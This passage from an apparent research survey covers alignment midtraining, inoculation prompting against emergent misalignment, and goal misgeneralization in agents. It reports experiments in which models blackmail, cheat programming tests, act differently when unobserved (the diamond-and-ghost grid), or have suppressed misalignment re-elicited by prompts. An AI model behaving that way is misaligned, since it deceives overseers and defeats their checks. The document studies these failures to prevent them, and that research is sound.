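The same researchers found that demonstrations alone had little effect. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests, and misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were the same in both sets of transcripts, so the explanations must have supplied the extra information. Conversations in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as much data.

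An interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted model spec midtraining for Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then on chats that displayed those traits. Their tests included a role-play in which a client tries to get an AI therapist to endorse delusions, and a five-turn conversation in which another model adapts its pressure to provoke a violation. Chat fine-tuning improved results on every safety test. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from chats, and general capabilities stayed about the same.

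The team spent many weeks on midtraining before getting a positive result, and several attempts seriously damaged the model's abilities. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model helped, because it had not yet learned chat skills that document training could erase.

Their synthetic chats also created new ambiguities. Examples meant to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests made it ask all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they also fit the rule "always ask". The team now has a language model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns, merges the patterns it finds, and counts how often each one occurs before training.

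OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, and a second copy on documents in which AIs choose the misaligned one. Both copies then received reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. On realistic chat tests they were mostly similar, and on agentic tests neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

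This experiment left out fine-tuning on demonstrations that fit the documents, a step that Li and colleagues found essential. It also used scenarios about AIs in general rather than an explained spec for the model itself. The experiment shows that documents about good behavior are not enough in every pipeline, but it did not test whether documents can settle an ambiguity in later demonstrations.

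### Coin or Charter

Baines and colleagues built a cleaner test of that question. In their invented setting, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages under one of two rules, Coin or Charter. Under Coin, the clerk maximizes profit by choosing the cheapest crews. Charter is a rulebook that doesn't mention cost. It limits the clerk to crews with enough skill, fewer than three voyages that week and any required specialty. The clerk then chooses the qualified crew with the fewest assignments that year, using further rules to break ties.

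Because prices are independent of the rulebook, the researchers could generate cases where the two rules give the same crew and cases where they give different ones. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow one of the rules. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the rules agreed, then tested it on assignments where the rules disagreed. They also repeated the fine-tuning with 164 examples (2%) replaced by ones that favored the other rule.

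| Rule in the documents | Follows that rule after ambiguous examples only | Follows that rule with 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

When all the fine-tuning data was ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which rule the model learned. When 2% of the examples contradicted the documents, most of this effect disappeared. Both results held across several model sizes and amounts of document training. The Bayes calculation makes the second result less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fit both rules, so a learner that kept to its prior would have ignored the only examples that distinguished them.

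Real fine-tuning data contain accidental correlations, as Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3, and some will contradict the spec. The documents' benefit declined similarly when Baines and colleagues added contrary examples to the agentic misalignment experiment. With 2% contrary data, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. At 20%, it reached 67%, the same as before any alignment training. The documents still gave some protection when there was little contrary data, but much less than Li and colleagues had reported.

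Changing the fine-tuning method also weakened the prior. In a version of Gemma 4, Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 points over a control when supervised examples followed. The increase was only 8 points when the documents were followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same kind of ambiguous task. After reinforcement learning, both the Charter model and the control mostly chose the cheaper crew.

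jbostock's *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage* describes the effect of long training on a smaller pair of models, two copies of Gemma 3 12B, each trained on only about 4 million tokens of Coin or Charter documents. Both were then fine-tuned on the same 2,048 ambiguous examples, repeated up to 32 times. The table shows their choices when the rules disagreed. The remaining answers followed neither rule.

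| Passes through the examples | Coin documents: chose Charter / Coin | Charter documents: chose Charter / Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 43% | 24% / 30% |
| 1 | 10% / 76% | 21% / 62% |
| 8 | 56% / 35% | 75% / 19% |
| 32 | 75% / 20% | 75% / 20% |

By the end of training, the documents made no difference. Both models first moved toward Coin and then toward Charter, although nothing in the examples favored either rule. The training process had its own biases, which eventually outweighed a weak prior, whereas in the Bayes calculation ambiguous data do not change the odds.

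The models did not learn the full Charter either, but a partial rule that nobody had written down. In a parallel run that updated all the weights, they reached about 99% accuracy on cases where the rules agreed. They chose the Charter's crew 75–79% of the time when the rules disagreed about which qualified crew came first, but only 32–36% of the time when the rules disagreed about whether a crew qualified at all. Each arm had a single training run and far fewer documents than the GLM experiment, so the result is best read as a warning against combining few documents with long fine-tuning.

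Baines and colleagues also asked whether documents can teach rules that the demonstrations leave out. They fine-tuned models on Charter choices that involved only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, GLM followed the Charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B followed it 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

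Results were worse with "Python 4", a fictional programming language. Models learned its rules from documents and were then fine-tuned on code that used only half of the rules. Their use of the other half fell during fine-tuning, from 75% to 50% in the largest model and from 48% to 9% in the smallest.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train on examples that display an unwanted trait along with a useful one. With *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model in each training prompt to display the unwanted trait, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use. Preventative steering is similar, but supplies the trait as a vector instead of an instruction.

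Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain inoculation prompting as a change to the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Suppose a malicious programmer would write insecure code half the time, and a good assistant one time in a hundred. Each example of insecure code then favors the malicious programmer by 50 to 1. If the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps as a teaching example, both would write it about equally often, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

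Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with short mathematics questions whose answers were always in Spanish and capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers with different system prompts, then gave it ordinary requests without those instructions.

| Instruction during training | Answers in Spanish afterward | Answers in capitals afterward |
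|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | almost never | often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | yes | almost never |

The answers were identical in all three cases, and the instruction determined which trait carried over. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, which also learned capitalization less well when asked for Spanish. A smaller Qwen model did not show this side effect.

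Tan and colleagues then applied the method to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

The meaning of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden errors worked, as did the general prompt about malice. A prompt with similar wording that left out the errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model an invented association between a persona and a trait. Prompts that relied on the association worked as inoculations only after this training. They suggest that an effective prompt makes the trait less surprising,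 which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behavior everywhere.

### Has the model only learned to respond to the prompt?

A less favorable explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the instruction is present. Every training example contains the same instruction, so "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when this instruction is present" fit the data equally well. If the model learned the second rule, removing the instruction would make the trait disappear, but the right cue could bring it back. The same conditioning could also suppress the trait the developer wanted to keep.

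In 2026, researchers tested this explanation in seven setups from earlier work on inoculation by replacing the instruction with irrelevant text, such as a fact about Venus. If inoculation depended only on meaning, the irrelevant text should have had no effect. But it noticeably weakened at least one of the learned traits in five of the setups, though not in the Spanish and capitals data.

They also rephrased the instruction, often in thousands of ways, so that no fixed wording appeared throughout the training data. If the model had tied its behavior to the exact words, rephrasing should bring the lost traits back. The wanted trait did recover in most setups, including in the Spanish and capitals data, but the unwanted one usually returned too. An exception was teaching French without capital letters, where rephrasing restored the French and kept the capitals suppressed. For insecure code,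 rephrasing removed the protection against emergent misalignment.

These experiments used fairly weak models and mostly one run per condition. The experimenters could not say how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditioning, though they believe that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly in the intended way. Results can also mislead when the prompt requests exactly what the training answers contain. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, so an apparently selective result may only mean that training did very little.

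Other evidence confirms that prompts can still bring out the suppressed behavior. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment, even though that sentence was never in its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that showed no misalignment on standard tests but behaved badly when a prompt resembled the training context, although inoculation still reduced how often this happened. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts restore the behavior more strongly when they produce internal activations closer to those of the original inoculation instruction. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in text, so a developer who searches only for similar wording may miss dangerous prompts.

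One response is to use a cue that no user can type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents that describe AIs behaving unsafely only in the context the token marks. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. It still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning answers, such as writing in German.

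The same system prompts did not reduce misalignment without the documents, which counts against the idea that any unusual prompt would have worked. But the method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and related prompts could still bring the behavior back. Ordinary inoculation with 64 paraphrased instructions suppressed harmful advice better than this method and broader misalignment about as well, so varying the wording did not remove the protection in that experiment.

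*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a shorter procedure in which the developer adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's entries to represent the unwanted trait. The developer then uses the token as the entire system prompt during fine-tuning and deletes its entries before release.

### Shifting the window

If inoculation works by making the data less surprising, a prompt that discourages a trait should make the model learn it more strongly from the same data. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested this in *Research note on window shifting training* using answer length, which is easy to measure and vary. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers at a time, using prompt prefixes to request replies ranging from short to very long.

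Let $L_{\text{data}}$ be the average length of the training answers and $L_{\text{prefix}}$ the average length that the original model produces with the training prefix. Averaged over the prompts used for testing, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\text{answer length after training}}{\text{answer length before training}} \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{prefix}}}{L_{\text{data}}}\right)^{-1/2}$$

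Suppose the training answers average 50 words. If the prefix would normally lead to 200-word answers, the ratio is 4, and the trained model's answers become half as long. If the prefix would normally lead to 25-word answers, the ratio is 0.5, and the trained model's answers become about 1.4 times as long. The relationship was similar in four other models.

Conditioning alone cannot easily explain the second case. A model that tied what it learned to the prefix should keep its outputs at their usual length without the prefix, but the output length of these models moved in the opposite direction from the prefix. Conditioning still played some part, because the effect was strongest when the test prefix matched the training prefix and weaker when the two were far apart.

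The researchers trained the model with a prefix that opposed the desired behavior and tested it with one that requested it, hoping for a stronger effect than ordinary fine-tuning gives. For short answers, this reduced length by 19.0%, compared with 20.1% for fine-tuning with no prefix. Training against the prefix had taught the model to pay less attention to instructions about length. The standard deviation of answer length across test prefixes, divided by the mean, was 0.81 in the original model and 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning, but 0.29 after training on short answers with a prefix that asked for very long ones.

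They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to programming problems that each included a wrong test case, so only a cheating program could pass every test. The training greatly reduced cheating, but whether the prefix encouraged or discouraged cheating made little difference. The evidence for window shifting therefore comes almost entirely from answer length.

### Stating the rule and checking that the model adopted it

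Midtraining requires the developer to describe the intended rule in words, and inoculation requires a description of the trait to avoid. The description can sometimes be loose. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger in its training data with a prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying it, but someone still had to suspect a trigger. A person who can label a cow on a beach may not be able to define a cow well enough to write a spec.

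Even after training on a good description of the rule, a model can answer questions about it correctly and still not follow it. The two GLM models trained on Charter documents, with and without the 2% of contrary examples, did about equally well on questions about the Charter's clauses and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. But one chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the other 13%. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, a Gemma model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter documents while working through an assignment and then picked the cheapest crew.

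Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could similarly memorize Claude's constitution without it affecting the model's behavior. Asking a model about its values can therefore test whether it learned the documents, but is a poor test of whether they led it to learn the intended rule instead of the spurious one.

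A behavioral conflict test is better evidence, especially if the developer steadily increases the downside of the intended action. Baines and colleagues did this by raising the price of the Charter's crew. The model trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate, while the model trained with 2% contrary examples chose it less often as the price rose.

The test cases should also differ in form from the fine-tuning data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of their blackmail tests lowered the measured blackmail rate but did not improve behavior in a broader automated assessment. Because later training can erase a prior, the developer needs to repeat the test on the final model, after all reinforcement learning.

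## Applying these methods to the goals of trained agents

Apart from the midtraining experiments on values, most of the evidence so far comes from models that give one answer to one input. An agent takes a series of actions, and it can carry a goal into a new situation. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though its training feedback was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal there, perhaps after a little further training. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has instead lost its skills, which is usually less harmful. The definition concerns behavior, so it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

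### The founding experiments

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "move right" were completely correlated. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

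They also ran a version of the cue-conflict test. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fit "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" equally well, and the agent's inductive bias favored color.

Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed. Their agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it was not given, and in training it had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe that reward and so had the information it needed to stop.

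These agents learned by reinforcement learning, but the same failure can occur without it. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. All ten examples fit both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least once". Given "6 + 2", the model asked "What's 6?"

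### What changes when the model acts

An agent's goal shows only over a whole course of action. Suppose a CoinRun level takes 100 steps and the coin lies in the middle. Before the agent reaches the coin, moving right and dodging monsters serves both goals, and the best actions for the two goals may differ on only five steps. Counted by steps, the mix rate is then 0.05, although the two goals lead to different outcomes in the level. A person who labels randomly chosen actions will mostly label ones that fit both goals, so comparing complete runs, or their end states, is more informative.

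Parts of the same agent can also follow different rules. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. An actor following the critic's rule would have stopped at the wall, but this one ran through it in all 114 cases. A developer who inspected only the critic would have misidentified the agent's goal.

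An agent's actions also affect which situations it encounters. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, it had created a situation in which the goals of collecting apples and collecting shields conflicted. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered such situations during training and behaved correctly.

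Unlabeled target inputs are harder to use with agents because an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. A classifier's developer can collect photographs before choosing a rule, and the choice will not affect which photographs arrive. But inputs collected by running one candidate agent may leave out situations that another would reach.

Some wrong choices are also irreversible. In another grid, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some standing, but only because a few trees still grew back. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent cut down every tree and none grew back.

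Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing tells it which is which, it can find out only by trying one, and by then it is too late to use the answer. An agent in this position has to get the information some other way or act so that it does not need it.

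### Planning for every reward that fits

If several goals fit the training data, an agent can look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for handwritten reward functions. It assumes that a designer chooses a reward by checking the behavior it produces in some training world. The written reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in that world, and much weaker evidence about anything the world did not contain.

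Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer really wants. The model assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\xi$ is a route that an agent following $\tilde w$ would take through the training world, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features along that route, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. If the training world has no lava, changing the weight on lava does not affect the likelihood, so every such weight stays as probable as it was before.

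The agent samples a set of possible weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ from this distribution and plans for the worst of them at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^{\top} \phi(s)$$

Suppose each step on dirt has a reward of −0.1. A short route to the target crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The reward for the lava square could be −5, 0 or +5, with equal probability.

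| Route | Average value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Around the lava | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Being uncertain about the goal is not enough to make an agent careful. An agent that maximizes average value drives through the lava because the lava's three possible values cancel out, while a cautious agent takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds under complete correlation. In one test, lava appeared only after training, and the cautious agent avoided it. In another, the readings from two terrain sensors had always matched during training, but new squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The agent went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. It also avoided lava when it received only 50-dimensional sensor readings with no separate indicator for lava. Results were much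 worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as the target.

The method does not identify the intended reward, so an agent that treats every unfamiliar thing as possibly terrible will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. If every available route is bad under some candidate reward, planning for the worst case may give little guidance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the agent will need to ask the designer further questions. Their method also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a world simple enough to plan in explicitly.

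### Choosing between learned rewards

When the input is an image, the developer can use diversification to produce the candidate rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, did this with ACE, the method that trains heads to disagree on selected inputs. Their training levels always had the coin at the right-hand end, so the correlation was complete. The procedure had five steps:

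1. Record images from the training levels, with the rewards they produced.
2. Explore 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps without any reward.
3. Use ACE to learn two reward functions that fit the training rewards but differ on the new images. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end.
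4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each function, and ask which one shows success.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers also trained a cautious agent that skipped the question and maximized the average of the two functions. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
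|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two learned rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time, as the first row shows, so success rates need to be compared with that baseline. Standard training beat it by less than 4 points, and one human choice raised the margin to 16. The ACE agents practiced in the new levels for 100,000 steps, but the original training lasted 200 million, so the extra practice alone probably does not explain the gain.

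This is the most direct evidence that diversification and a single human answer can select an agent's goal. It comes from one game, and with the chosen reward the agent still failed to collect the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and one of the other researchers worked at Aligned AI, which has a commercial interest in ACE. Averaging worked fairly well here because an agent can usually get the coin and then reach the end of the level. It would help less if achieving one candidate goal ruled out the other.

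### Asking a mentor for help

An agent could also act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun under complete correlation in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right end, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, it took the action the mentor recommended.

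The simplest rules for asking used the agent's confidence in its next action. For example, the agent could ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training data and compared five confidence measures at equal rates of asking. With each measure, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, and the differences among the five were not significant.

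But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin came into view, which was the one real difference from training. An anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data, did somewhat better than the confidence measures. Asking at random moments clearly beat the confidence measures and did about as well as the best version of the detector, probably because many random requests came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

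To see how much the timing could improve, the researchers trained two more networks to decide when to ask, using levels where the coin had been moved. A developer could not normally train on such levels, but the results help explain the failure. Both networks did far better than every other method.

| Input to the network | Asks when the coin is visible | Asks when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
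| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The network that received the screen as input learned to ask about the coin, while the one that received only the agent's internal features learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward without detecting it. An agent's uncertainty cannot reveal a change that its features do not represent. The networks trained on digit-and-vehicle images were different, because they represented the vehicle internally although they never used it.

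The mentor's help also did not change the agent's goal in this experiment. The mentor's actions corrected the agent in individual runs, but the agent did not train on those actions, so it would make the same mistake in the next level. A developer could train the agent on the mentor's answers, but answers from steps where both goals recommend the same action would still not distinguish the two goals.

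Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included games, mazes and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 of the 19, performance rose substantially when they replaced the method with a network trained to ask under the test conditions, so better rules for asking exist but current methods do not find them. The test tasks were mostly harder or more varied versions of the training tasks, such as CoinRun levels of a different difficulty. The experiments therefore measure whether an agent notices that it lacks skill, and do not cover the case where two goals are completely correlated in training.

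Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's average reward can approach that of a mentor while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls toward zero. The agent starts with no knowledge and can ask the mentor to demonstrate an action at any step. It never gets to start over, and some of its mistakes may be permanent. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks when its current state is far from the states it already knows about.

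The proof assumes that the agent has a suitable measure of distance between states and that what it learns in one state applies to nearby ones. The CoinRun agent would fail this condition if it used its own features to measure distance, because a level with a moved coin would look like an ordinary level. The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If states vary in $n$ dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows roughly as

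$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

The average shortfall per step then shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1 and about 4 million times as many when $n$ is 10. The result is purely theoretical, so it includes no test with completely correlated goals.

### Editing a network that seeks cheese

A developer who can find a goal inside a network may be able to change it without new training data. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" were therefore almost perfectly correlated, but the agent still had to locate the cheese within the region.

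The agent had learned some of each goal, and it followed neither consistently when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close.

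About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity showed where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the point of choice in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the information they carried about the cheese's position.

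The researchers then set just one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They could redirect it more easily toward squares near its usual path to the corner than toward distant ones. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

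They also tried steering vectors. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the agent's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and a "corner vector" by a similar comparison.

| Edit | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | no effect on going to the cheese |
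| Add the corner vector | more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | no less likely to go to the corner |

A developer who wanted the agent to find cheese would need the second or fourth edit, and neither worked. The two edits that worked made the agent's behavior worse. The experiment shows that people can change which goal an agent pursues by editing its activations, but not that they can replace the spurious goal with the intended one. Redirecting the agent by hand works only if the developer already knows where the cheese is.

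Editing may also be impossible under complete correlation. The maze agent had to track the cheese because the cheese's position varied a little during training, which is probably why the researchers could find a representation of it in the network. The CoinRun agent did not need to track the coin, and if its network does not represent the coin, editing has no coin feature to strengthen.

### Routing what an agent learns

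A developer can also use *gradient routing* to choose which part of the network learns each behavior during training, by limiting which weights each training example can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a test in a 5-by-5 grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, but the developer can observe the outcome in only some episodes. The agent can tell which squares the developer can see.

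Ordinary training gave the agent a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost in the developer's view, and +1 for reaching the diamond or reaching the ghost unobserved. This reward favors the wrong rule because, with a discount of 3% per step, an unobserved ghost two steps away is worth 0.94 and a diamond six steps away is worth only 0.83. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when the developer could see it and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise.

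For gradient routing, the researchers used a network with two *experts*, or separate modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended at a visible diamond or ghost, only the expert for that object learned from it, and the gate learned to activate that expert. In the other episodes, the whole network trained normally. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

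This worked to some extent even when the developer could see only 1% of the squares. At 5%, the diamond expert performed about as well as agents trained with the other methods and six times as much oversight. Agents trained with one of those methods, which used only the visible episodes, never learned the task properly. The researchers suggest that once the labeled episodes have created a module for reaching diamonds, the network also uses it in unlabeled episodes, which makes learning the skill elsewhere less necessary.

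The visible episodes distinguished diamonds from ghosts, so the correlation in the experiment was not complete. Without them, the developer would not know which expert to train on which episode. The researchers call the setting simplistic and narrow, and warn that removing part of a network will not generally leave an agent that behaves sensibly.

### Minimax-regret training

If a simulator can produce situations that separate the goals, the developer can make sure the agent trains on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how to do this when such situations are very rare. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the intended one. One example is a maze with the cheese away from the corner.

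Standard training maximizes the agent's average return (its total discounted reward) over the training levels. *Minimax-regret* training instead tries to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible. In a level $\theta$, the regret of an agent $\pi$ is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

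During training, an adversary looks for a mix of levels with high regret, and the agent trains on that mix.

Suppose one training level in a thousand distinguishes going to the cheese from going to the corner. One agent always goes to the corner. Another goes to the cheese but is slightly slow, which lowers its reward by 0.002 in every level.

| Agent | Return in ordinary levels | Return in distinguishing levels | Average return | Largest regret |
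|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, slightly slowly | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The agent with the wrong goal has the higher average return, but its maximum regret is close to the worst possible, because an adversary can make it fail every time by presenting only levels where the two goals call for different behavior.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may pursue the wrong goal wherever the goals differ, if the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$. But they also prove that if an agent's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mix of levels from the same set, including the mix it meets in use. Measuring regret instead of raw return also keeps the adversary from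 choosing impossible levels, because regret is zero when no agent can reach the cheese, such as when it is behind a solid wall.

Real training only approximates this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling of levels with two adversarial methods. The simpler one, *prioritized level replay*, alternates between two steps:

1. Sample new levels from the training distribution, estimate the agent's regret in each, and keep those with the highest regret in a store.
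2. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their regret estimates.

At a share of 0.001, distinguishing levels rarely appear in the sample. But when one does and the agent fails in it, the level stays in the store and the agent trains on it repeatedly. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed versions that have high regret.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return, and the researchers tried two ways of getting one. The first takes the highest return achieved so far in any attempt at a level and subtracts the current agent's average. The second uses an algorithm that solves the level exactly, which is practical in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

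In three grid environments, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training data from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with separate runs at 0 and 1. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share that random sampling needed to produce an agent with the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
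|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests with keys | collect keys | ten keys and three chests | 10% |

Agents trained by random sampling pursued the wrong goal below these shares, so the 2% that was enough in the earlier CoinRun experiments is not always enough.

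With the cheese in the corner, every combination of adversarial method and regret estimate worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000. Every other combination failed when the share was low enough, and prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust overall.

ACCEL did worse than random sampling on keys and chests when it had to estimate regret from past attempts. Suppose a level has three chests and every attempt so far has opened one. The estimated regret is zero, although a better agent could open two more, so the adversary does not select the level that would teach the agent the most. Levels with few chests are especially likely to cause this mistake, because agents seldom open all the chests by chance.

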